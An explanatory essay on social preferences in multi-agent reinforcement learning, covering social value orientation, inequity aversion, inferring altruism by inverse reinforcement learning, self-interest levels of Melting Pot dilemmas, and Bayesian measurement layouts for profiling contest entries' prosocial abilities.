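Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If agent *i* receives $r_i$ and the others receive $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the reward angle is

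$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

The angle is 0° if the agent gets 4 and the others get nothing, 45° if everyone gets the same, and 90° if the agent gets nothing and the others get 4. An agent's social value orientation is the angle it aims for. McKee and colleagues built this aim into the reward by subtracting a penalty for missing it:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta\rvert,$$

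where *w* sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty depends on the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own, rather than on the amounts, so it can give an agent a reason to hurt others. For example, if an agent aims for 45° and gets 2 while the others average 4, its angle is 63.4°. The penalty would disappear if the others' average fell to 2.

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by rewarding agents with a weighted sum of their own reward and the others' average reward, $r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$. For angles $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, a gain for the others never lowers this sum. As with Pant and Yu's integrated reward, cooperating is the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 if the partner's payoff counts for more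 than a third as much as the player's own. Here, that requires an angle above 18.4°.

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave their agents inequity aversion, where an agent loses *α* for each point it is behind another player and *β* for each point it is ahead. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4 − 4*β*, so cooperating is better if *β* is above 0.25. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −4*α* and defecting is worth 1, so the agent still defects. Inequity aversion with *β* above 0.25 therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, while a large enough angle in the weighted sum makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does.

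### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents do better in a population with varied orientations. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play two games. Cleanup is a version of Clean Up, and in HarvestPatch apples grow in separate patches that never recover once bare. Each game had 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same orientation of 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 mixed populations, in which orientations varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table gives the group's total return and equality, where an equality of 1 means equal shares.

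| Population | Average angle | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups made up entirely of altruists (90°) earned high returns but shared them very unequally. Although every agent preferred the others to have the apples, some had to eat them, so most agents did the work that kept apples growing and a few specialised in eating.

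Because a high total can hide this inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. Mixed populations had higher medians in both HarvestPatch (27.8 versus 15.8) and Cleanup (14.4 versus 4.2). They concluded that diversity helps agents learn more general policies.

These figures are weaker evidence for diversity itself than they seem, because the mixed and uniform populations also differed in average orientation. The mixed populations did best at averages of 60° and 75°, where there was no uniform population to compare them with. At 45°, the only average they shared, the difference in HarvestPatch returns was small compared with the variation between runs, and both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations went with a higher median in HarvestPatch when the average orientation was high, but the researchers found no significant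 effect of spread in Cleanup.

The link between an agent's orientation and its behaviour is clearer. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with larger angles more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and went to clean while more apples were still in view. Each comparison comes from a single population, so the results may not hold for others.

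An agent whose reward includes a concern for others may still not help them. The uniform 45° population earned almost nothing in Cleanup, although its agents were rewarded for equal shares. They may have failed to learn that cleaning leads to more reward later, which would be a lack of ability. Or they may have had little reason to clean, since shares can be equal when everyone has almost nothing.

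### Later experiments

Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent with partners of different orientations. In two-player Melting Pot games, they first trained partners at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative angle means the agent gains when others lose. The selfish agent then learned to earn as much as it could from these partners.

In Stag Hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned the reverse, giving way to defectors and exploiting cooperators. It had no concern for others in either game, so its cooperation in Stag Hunt shows that it was able to cooperate, but not that it was willing to benefit others for their own sake.

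In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent always defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with an angle above 33.7° gets a higher weighted sum by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The partners at 60° and 75° therefore had reason to always cooperate, and those at 0° and −15° had reason to always defect. A selfish agent does best by defecting against either kind of partner.

Agents trained with these varied partners scored only slightly higher in Melting Pot's Stag Hunt test scenarios than agents trained with selfish partners (a normalised score of 0.876 versus 0.856). They scored lower in Chicken (0.696 versus 0.745) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.738 versus 0.777). The scores are averages from three training runs.

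All these social preferences require an agent to know what others earn, which it usually can't observe outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same predictor to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The agents still need access to each other's observations and actions during training.

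In all three games the researchers tested, including Clean Up, their best agents achieved higher total returns than ordinary selfish learners. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents using these estimates earned more in total than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In an apple-harvesting game, agents that saw the true rewards earned the highest total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

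The method works most directly when all players have the same preferences, as in the main experiments. In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent that prefers red berries would overestimate how much a red berry benefits a player that prefers green ones, so it might be willing to help but choose the wrong way to do it.

### Inferring concern from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward. A researcher records what an agent does and looks for the rewards that would make those actions sensible. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this to estimate an agent's concern for others separately from its own goals. In a group of *n* agents, they assume that agent *i* acts on the reward

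$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward, meaning what it wants for itself, and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism level. A selfish agent has a level of 0. An agent with a level of 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own, and one with a negative level gains from harming others. For angles below 90°, this is the weighted sum of Madhushani and colleagues on a different scale, with *λ* = tan *θ*.

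One set of partners may not be enough to separate the two parts of the reward. Suppose a cook keeps handing tomatoes to a colleague who turns them into soup. The cook may like handing over tomatoes, or may want the colleague to succeed in delivering soup. If a new colleague leaves the tomatoes on the counter, only a cook who likes handing them over has a reason to continue.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this point. Even if the altruism levels are known, recordings from one group are consistent with many possible intrinsic rewards. But if each agent appears in two groups, and its partners affect what happens next in sufficiently different ways, the recordings determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. For games played in pairs, three agents can be enough, since A can play with B, B with C, and A with C.

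The proof assumes that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_i(s,a')}},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the long-run value the agent can expect from the action, given how the others behave. The larger *β* is, the less often the agent makes mistakes.

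Real recordings are limited, so the researchers developed two Bayesian methods. Both start with a range of possible rewards and altruism levels and use the recordings to judge which are more plausible. The direct method calculates the equilibrium for each combination of rewards and altruism levels, then checks how likely the recorded actions would be under that equilibrium. The policy-first method estimates the agents' policies from the recordings, then favours combinations under which those policies are nearly optimal. It measures how close a policy is to optimal either by how much an agent could gain by changing it, or by how far it deviates from the formula above.

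The main test used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. Four agents, with altruism levels between −5 and 5, played in all four possible groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings in total, whether from one group or four. In the table, an error of 0 means a perfect estimate, and 1 is the expected error of random guessing.

| Method | Altruism error with four groups | Altruism error with one group |
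|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, distance from the formula | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, possible gain | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Two existing methods, which used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. The direct method did well even with one group, but it took about 16 times as long as the best policy-first version and was less reliable in four-player games. The recorded agents also followed the equilibrium formula, which suits these methods, whereas agents trained with deep reinforcement learning may make quite different mistakes.

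These errors are averages of squared differences, which makes them look smaller than they are. If random guessing means drawing a level uniformly between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 means that estimates are typically off by about 0.6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold between defecting and cooperating is an altruism level of only 1/3. The best method could therefore distinguish strong altruists from strongly antisocial agents, but it might confuse a selfish agent with a mildly altruistic one.

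In a second test, three slightly antisocial chefs took turns working in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred intrinsic rewards to build an AI partner with adjustable altruism. With recordings from all three pairs, the best method produced a partner almost as helpful as one given the chefs' true rewards. With the older method MAMQL, increasing the partner's intended altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because MAMQL had inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly.

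This is good evidence that the method recovered the chefs' goals, but not that it measured their altruism precisely. Their true altruism levels were all between −0.25 and 0. If random guessing is interpreted as before, the reported altruism error of 0.008 means the estimates were typically off by about 0.26, so estimating 0 for every chef would have been more accurate.

### Telling a reciprocator from an altruist

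Suppose a selfish agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner and many rounds remain. Defecting would gain it 1 point now but lose it at least 3 points later if it returned to cooperation, so it cooperates. An altruist with *λ* = 0.5 also cooperates. Recording more of these rounds won't distinguish the two agents, because they make the same choices.

A researcher can separate them by removing the future benefit of cooperating.

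| Situation | Selfish reciprocator | Altruist with *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat partner, many rounds left | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Announced final round, partner expected to cooperate | Defects, for 4 instead of 3 | Cooperates, for 4.5 instead of 4 |
| One choice that the partner never finds out about | Defects | Cooperates |
| Partner that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

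The altruist values mutual cooperation in the final round at 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and defecting at 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.

However, an agent may cooperate in the final round without being altruistic, either because it didn't understand the announcement that the round was the last or because it is following a habit from training. The researcher should therefore test whether the agent responds to the same announcement when its choice affects no other player, for example by using up a resource that becomes worthless after the last round.

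Unobserved choices can also show how strong an agent's concern is. The researcher can let the agent give up 1 point so that its partner gains a certain number. An agent with *λ* = 0.5 should accept if the partner gains more than 2 points and refuse if the partner gains less. Varying the partner's gain gives a range for *λ*, if the agent has learned what its choices do.

Inverse reinforcement learning can use the same kind of evidence. If the recorded state includes earlier moves, an altruism level of 0 can explain why a selfish agent cooperates with tit-for-tat. Recordings of the agent with a partner that always cooperates then show that it isn't an altruist. But Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent's altruism level is the same with every partner. An agent that cares about kind partners and wants to hurt unkind ones has no single altruism level, so one estimate for all its partners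 would be misleading.

### How much self-interest a game allows

Whether concern for others leads to cooperation also depends on the game. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du et al., 2023) uses a game's self-interest level to measure how much concern the game requires. This level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. The players agree in advance to give the rest to each other, so each benefits from the others' success while remaining selfish.

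If each of *n* players keeps a share *s* and divides the rest equally among the others, player *i* receives

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Consider two players with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives a player 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3, and defecting gives 4*s*. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 4(1 − *s*) and defecting gives *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1. Both comparisons lead to the same condition:

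$$3 \ge 4s \iff s \le 0.75, \qquad 4(1-s) \ge 1 \iff s \le 0.75.$$

| Share kept | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 |

The self-interest level of this game is 0.75. At this share the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and below it cooperation is strictly better. With Melting Pot's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the level for a single meeting is 0.6, because exploiting a cooperator brings a larger reward there.

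A player that keeps a share *s* gives the others' average reward (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much weight as its own. When *s* is 0.75, this ratio is 1/3, which is the altruism level needed to cooperate without transfers. A game's self-interest level therefore also measures how willing an agent must be to benefit others for it to cooperate when it expects nothing in return.

### Estimating the level in richer games

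In a game with a map, no one can list all the strategies and compare them by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents in three Melting Pot games:

1. They trained one selfish agent and added others until the game was full, so that each could learn the game before facing a crowd.
2. They introduced reward sharing and reduced the share each agent kept in steps, continuing the training each time.
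3. They chose the largest share at which the group's total return was not significantly worse than the best total they had found.

Starting from selfish agents makes the test harder, since the agents have to abandon habits that used to pay.

In Commons Harvest, where seven agents can exhaust patches of apples, the average total reward was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the researchers put the level between 29% and 33%. In seven-player Clean Up, they put it between 25% and 29%. An agent that keeps 25% values an apple it eats twice as much as an apple eaten by any one of the other six.

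These levels correspond to social value orientation angles of around 70°. This fits the results of McKee and colleagues, whose mixed populations earned little reward in Cleanup when their average angle was 45°, more at 60° and by far the most at 75°. The comparison is only rough, because their game had five players and their agents aimed for a target angle rather than maximising a weighted sum.

The estimates also depend on how well the agents learned. Each comes from five training runs. In Clean Up, the total at a share of 0.29 was worse than the best total (p = 0.06), but this difference counted as significant only because the researchers had set the threshold at 0.1. In Commons Harvest, even the best group of seven earned less than a single agent playing alone, so the agents had not found the best way to share the orchard.

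The third game, Externality Mushrooms, shows that a lack of skill can look like selfishness. Eating a red mushroom rewards only the eater, while eating a green one rewards everyone. Selfish agents trained in the full game from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. They would have earned more by eating green ones, because this makes more green mushrooms grow, and everyone is rewarded when others eat those. Agents that trained with gradually more players discovered this, and sharing rewards brought no further improvement. Willis and colleagues concluded that the game was not a social dilemma by their definition.

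## Inferring separate abilities from scores

Willis and colleagues found that some of their agents lacked skill rather than goodwill by comparing them with agents trained in another way, which did better. Contest organisers can't retrain the entries and may have little more than a table of scores, but they can still learn about why agents succeed by comparing scores across tasks that make different demands.

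Suppose an agent fails to fetch a reward it saw disappear behind one of three walls. It may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or may be unable to get around the wall. If it succeeds at a second task that requires good memory and a third that requires good navigation, the failure probably comes from not understanding hidden objects. We could not infer this from its average score of two successes in three tasks.

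*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to introduce the measurement layout, a Bayesian model for inferring a system's abilities from its pattern of successes and failures. In 2025, Tešić and colleagues applied the method to the Melting Pot contest.

### How a measurement layout works

A researcher first labels every task with its demands, such as how far away the reward is. The system under test has an unknown level of each matching ability. It may also have biases, such as a habit of turning left, and a noise level that covers whatever the model can't explain. Formulas called linking functions then turn demands and abilities into a probability of success. A common one takes the difference between ability *a* and demand *d*:

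$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a-d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

The probability is 0.5 when ability equals demand, about 0.88 when ability is 2 units higher and about 0.12 when it is 2 units lower.

If a task needs several abilities, the researcher also has to decide whether one can make up for another. Good vision is no use to an agent that can't navigate, so the model multiplies the probabilities for the two abilities. With 0.9 for vision and 0.1 for navigation, the agent succeeds 9% of the time. If either ability were enough on its own, some form of sum or average would fit better. Researchers base these decisions on their knowledge of the task, so the model's structure can be wrong even when the scores are accurate.

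The completed model estimates each of an agent's abilities from the task demands and the agent's scores. It can then use this ability profile to predict the agent's score on a new task, given that task's demands.

The logistic formula comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse tests. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together, from a table of who answered what correctly. Both estimates are relative to the group, so a question looks easier if strong students take the test. Burden and colleagues point out that adding people or questions can therefore change existing estimates, which is a problem in AI because new systems keep arriving. A measurement layout takes the demands as given and can assess one system from its own results.

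It needs many varied tasks to do so, because scores can't separate two demands that always occur together.

Researchers who only want to predict scores can use an assessor, a model trained on past results to predict a system's score from features of the task. An assessor can use any machine learning method, and a flexible one can find patterns that nobody thought to put into a formula. But an assessor doesn't infer abilities. Tešić and colleagues note that even the coefficients of a simple regression depend on which tasks were in the test, whereas an ability should be a property of the agent. A flexible assessor may also learn that an agent succeeds when a demand is low or high but fails in between, which is hard to interpret as an ability.

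| Method | Results it needs | Where task difficulty comes from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | Many systems on the same tasks | Estimated from the results | Abilities relative to the group |
| Assessor | One or more systems on many tasks | Learned from task features | Predicted scores |
| Measurement layout | One system on many varied tasks | Demands labelled by researchers | Abilities and predicted scores |

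### Tests on simpler abilities

Burden and colleagues first tried the method on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents look for rewards in a three-dimensional arena. They chose 69 tasks that needed little more than seeing the reward and going to it. Their model had two abilities, navigation and vision, as well as a left-right bias and a noise level. The probability of navigating successfully was

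$$\sigma\left(N - D\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}B\right) + e\right),$$

where *N* is the agent's navigation ability and *D* is the distance to the reward. *B* is 0 if the reward is in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as 50% further away. The term *e* is positive when the agent's bias points towards the reward and negative when it points away. A similar formula compared vision with the size of the reward, and the model multiplied the two results before adding noise.

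Agents with similar scores could have different inferred profiles. Two entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, succeeded in 30% and 28% of the tasks. The model estimated Thursday's navigation ability at 0.71 and MadStorks' at 0.39, on a scale up to 5.3. In the model, a strong bias to the right partly accounted for Thursday's poor results. However, the navigation estimates have standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.33, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The profiles are based on only 69 tasks, so the explanations drawn from them are tentative.

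As a firmer test, the researchers hid 20% of the tasks, inferred each agent's profile from the rest, and predicted its chance of success on the hidden ones, repeating this 15 times. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout predicted results better than the agent's average. For agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, the average was already a good predictor.

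Better predictions don't prove that the inferred abilities are real, because nobody knew the entrants' true abilities. The researchers therefore split into two teams for a second experiment. Team A invented 30 artificial agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a test of object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. Team B, who knew the test but not the agents, tried to infer each agent's strengths and weaknesses from its results.

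Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that understood hidden objects but had one weakness, such as poor navigation. But it didn't detect the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to where they last saw the reward.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in some of the estimates, with abilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

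| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built only from features in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Climbing ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |

If true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29. The estimates of object permanence across all 30 agents are therefore not impressive, but those for the 13 agents that suited the model are much better.

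One agent reliably found rewards hidden in a row of cups but passed only 10% of other tasks. The model had no label for the type of task, so it attributed the failures to a lack of object permanence and poor ability with platforms, which were absent from the cup tasks. A measurement layout can assign a failure to the wrong ability when its labels leave out the real cause. It also can't distinguish an ability from an imitation of it unless some of the tasks make the imitation fail. This is a serious limitation for measuring prosocial abilities, because a selfish agent often has reason to act like a cooperative one.

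### The contest organisers' first layout

Trivedi and colleagues used measurement layouts in the contest report. They labelled the 51 scenarios with 16 tags describing what each required for cooperation. Their first model used only four of these tags (resident mode, visitor mode, defence and flexibility). It also treated each of the four substrates as a demand, so an agent had abilities such as "Clean Up ability" and "Territory ability" as well as the four based on tags. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains that the model applied the logistic formula to the difference between each ability and its demand, then multiplied the eight results and a noise term together.

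The organisers fitted the model separately to eight entries. The best-scoring entry, from Team 1, did very well on the visitor, defence and flexibility abilities, despite its poor results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An entry from Team 11 was weak on almost every ability but had the highest ability in Allelopathic Harvest. These profiles help a developer find an agent's weakest game, but a substrate ability adds little to the agent's score on that substrate. An agent could have a high Clean Up ability because it shares the cleaning or because it leaves the cleaning to others.

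To test the predictions, the organisers hid 10% of the scenarios, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated this three times. They compared the layout with the entry's average score and with an assessor based on XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the mean squared error on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The averages in the appendix don't quite match its results for the eight entries, so the table shows both.

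| Prediction based on | Printed average | Average calculated from the eight entries |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's average score | 0.042 | 0.055 |
| Measurement layout | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| XGBoost assessor | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The order is the same either way. Errors of 0.012, 0.025 and 0.042 correspond to missing the score by about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.20, respectively. Nearly half of the layout's improvement over the average score comes from the Team 11 entry, whose error fell from 0.120 to 0.012. For one other entry, the layout did no better than the average.

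The assessor also had more data, because it learned from all eight entries together (408 results), whereas each layout used the results of only one entry. When the assessor predicted a team's score in a scenario, its training data probably included other teams' results in that scenario. Each error is also based on only about 15 predictions, since 10% of 51 scenarios is about five. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the labels help to predict scores, but weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using a layout to get an ability profile.

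### From 16 demands to seven

The 2025 analysis by Tešić and colleagues, all of whom had also worked on the contest report, replaced the substrate abilities with prosocial ones. It covered 26 entries from 12 teams. The contest had recorded 80 episodes per scenario for 18 of the entries and 20 per scenario for the eight weaker ones.

The researchers averaged the scores in blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries and four for the weaker ones. An entry with 80 episodes per scenario contributed 816 results across the 51 scenarios. Averaging removes some random variation, but it would hide any steady change over the episodes. To check for such a change, the researchers regressed score on episode number and found a slope of zero (p = 0.84). Finally, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

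Each of the 16 demands is either present or absent in a scenario. Tešić and colleagues reduced them to seven in two steps. They first removed duplicates, which left 13 demands. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism were present in exactly the same scenarios, so they kept only time pressure. Teaching and sanctioning also duplicated each other, so they kept only teaching.

They then kept only the demands associated with lower scores among the 18 stronger entries. They reasoned that a demand makes a task harder, so a label doesn't measure difficulty if agents score higher when it is present. This removed six more demands, including resident mode, defence and flexibility. The seven remaining demands were visitor mode, prosocial newcomers, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

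This second step gives the model demands it can use, but it also makes the set of abilities depend partly on the scores. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that demands associated with higher scores might also represent important abilities if researchers reversed their meaning, but say the contest provided too little data to try this.

### The model line by line

The model has eight unknown quantities that determine an entry's expected scores, one for each of the seven abilities and one for the base chance. A ninth determines how widely the scores vary. For ability *j* and result *i*, where a result is the average score in one five-episode block, the model is

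$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_j &\sim \text{Beta}(1,1) && \text{(ability)}\\
\rho &\sim \text{Beta}(5,1) && \text{(base chance)}\\
\lambda_{i,j} &= \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if } \delta_{i,j}=1\\ \rho & \text{if } \delta_{i,j}=0\end{cases} && \text{(local performance)}\\
\Lambda_i &= \prod_j \lambda_{i,j} && \text{(overall performance)}\\
\nu &\sim \text{HalfNormal}(5) && \text{(concentration)}\\
p_i &\sim \text{Beta}\bigl(\Lambda_i\nu,\ (1-\Lambda_i)\nu\bigr) && \text{(observed score)}
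\end{aligned}$$

The first line defines each ability $\theta_j$ as a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely before the model is fitted to any scores. The researchers interpret this number as the probability that the entry has the ability when a scenario calls for it. Unlike the abilities in the Animal-AI model, it has no natural unit such as distance, because a yes-or-no demand records only whether a scenario needs the ability, not how much of it.

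Where a demand is absent, the model uses the base chance $\rho$ in place of the matching ability. The researchers expected entries to do well in those cases, so they gave higher values of $\rho$ more weight. Before the model is fitted to the scores, the average base chance is 0.83 and the probability of a value below 0.5 is 3%.

The third line sets the local performance $\lambda_{i,j}$ according to the label $\delta_{i,j}$, which is 1 if the scenario makes demand *j* and 0 if it doesn't. If a scenario demands convention following, for example, the local performance for that demand equals the entry's convention-following ability. Otherwise it equals the base chance.

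The fourth line multiplies the seven local performances, so one ability can't fully make up for another, as with vision and navigation. An agent that follows conventions well but can't reciprocate will have a low expected score in a scenario that demands both.

The last two lines allow for variation between blocks. The observed score $p_i$ comes from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with mean $\Lambda_i$. The larger $\nu$ is, the more closely scores cluster around that mean. With a mean of 0.33, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 if $\nu$ is 10 and 0.08 if it is 37. The prior gives a 95% probability that $\nu$ is below 10, but all 26 estimates are between 10.5 and 37.8, so the scores varied less than expected under the prior.

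The researchers fitted the model with a program that explores combinations of the nine unknowns and spends more time on those that make the observed scores more likely. They ran it separately for each entry, in four chains of 4,000 steps each, and the chains agreed closely. The results are therefore a reliable calculation of what the model implies, though the model may be wrong.

It helps to rewrite the expected score as

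$$\Lambda_i = \rho^7 \prod_{j\ \text{demanded}} \frac{\theta_j}{\rho}.$$

Each demand multiplies the expected score by the ability divided by the base chance. Whether an ability of 0.7 raises or lowers the expected score therefore depends on the base chance. If the base chance is 0.8, the demand lowers the expected score by about 13%. If the ability is above the base chance, the entry is expected to do better when the demand is present.

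The formula also implies that an entry's expected score is $\rho^7$ when there are no demands. Tešić and colleagues, however, describe the probability of success in that case as the base chance $\rho$ itself, which would be much higher. The calculations below use the printed formula.

### A worked example

The entry team_2_id_6 has an estimated base chance of 0.853 and a convention-following ability of 0.351. For team_4_id_17, the estimates are 0.806 and 0.698. In a scenario without any of the seven demands, their expected scores are

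$$0.853^7 \approx 0.33, \qquad 0.806^7 \approx 0.22.$$

If the scenario demands only convention following, the ability replaces one of the seven base chances:

$$0.853^6 \times 0.351 \approx 0.14, \qquad 0.806^6 \times 0.698 \approx 0.19.$$

The Team 2 entry is ahead in the first scenario and behind in the second. The convention demand cuts the Team 2 entry's expected score by 59% and the Team 4 entry's by 13%. The table also includes other demands.

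| Demands present | team_2_id_6 | team_4_id_17 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Visitor mode | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Convention following | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Convention following and visitor mode | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Convention following and reciprocity | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Which entry looks better overall depends on the mix of scenarios. Team 2's entry would look better in a contest with few demands, or with many scenarios that demand only visitor mode, while Team 4's would look better in one with many conventions and reciprocating partners.

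The reversal for convention following doesn't depend on the exact estimates. Each estimate has a 94% interval, a range that has a 94% probability, under the model, of containing the true value. Taking the most favourable end of both intervals for the Team 2 entry and the least favourable end of both for the Team 4 entry gives 0.159 and 0.161, so the order still reverses, though narrowly. However, 0.14 and 0.19 are averages, and scores in single blocks typically vary by about 0.1 around them, so the Team 2 entry would still score higher in many individual comparisons.

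The Team 4 entry's expected score is slightly higher when a scenario demands only reciprocity (0.23) than when it makes none of the demands in the table (0.22), because the entry's reciprocity ability of 0.834 is above its base chance.

### How accurate the predictions are

Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of each entry's results and used it to predict the other 20%. They compared its predictions with those of three assessors that used the same seven demands. The first was a linear regression, which adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each demand. The second was XGBoost, and the third was TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables of data. As a baseline, they predicted that every score would equal the entry's average in the training data.

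The layout and all three assessors beat the baseline for most entries, and the exceptions were among the weakest. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than the other two methods, probably because they can learn how particular combinations of demands affect the score.

The layout was about as accurate as linear regression, which makes sense because both use eight numbers to predict a score. Linear regression uses one for each of the seven demands and one for the starting level. The main difference is that the layout multiplies where regression adds. The similar accuracy is evidence that the layout uses the labels about as well as a standard method does. It doesn't show that the labels correspond to real abilities, because seven labels with meaningless names would predict just as well if they marked the same scenarios.

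The test was also easier than predicting performance in a new social situation. The team divided the results by block rather than by scenario. The 653 results used for training, out of 816, can't all have come from whole scenarios, because 653 isn't a multiple of 16. Most scenarios must therefore have had blocks in both parts of the data, so the model often predicted further results from scenarios it had already seen. The contest report's test was harder in this respect because it hid whole scenarios from the layout. Researchers would need to hide whole scenarios again and use the seven prosocial demands to find out whether an ability profile predicts how an entry will handle unfamiliar scenarios.

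For several entries, neither the layout nor the assessors predicted scores well. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the demands may leave out something important about these entries. All four methods make the same prediction for any two scenarios with the same seven labels, even if one takes place in Clean Up and the other in Territory.

The researchers interpreted profiles only for entries where the layout's R², the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for, was above 0.25. An entry could pass with nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. This filter removes the least informative profiles, but the threshold is low for drawing conclusions about what an agent can do.

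### What the profiles show

The table gives the estimates for three entries, with 94% intervals in brackets. The first is the highest-scoring entry in the contest.

| | team_1_id_3 | team_2_id_6 | team_4_id_17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 0.81 (0.80–0.81) |
| Visitor mode | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) |
| Convention following | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.35 (0.31–0.40) | 0.70 (0.62–0.77) |
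| Reciprocity | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.54 (0.49–0.59) | 0.83 (0.76–0.91) |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 (0.30–0.55) | 0.38 (0.25–0.51) | 0.57 (0.38–0.77) |
| Time pressure | 0.39 (0.31–0.48) | 0.39 (0.30–0.48) | 0.59 (0.46–0.72) |
| Teaching | 0.77 (0.61–0.93) | 0.74 (0.58–0.91) | 0.63 (0.51–0.77) |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.68 (0.53–0.84) | 0.69 (0.55–0.83) |

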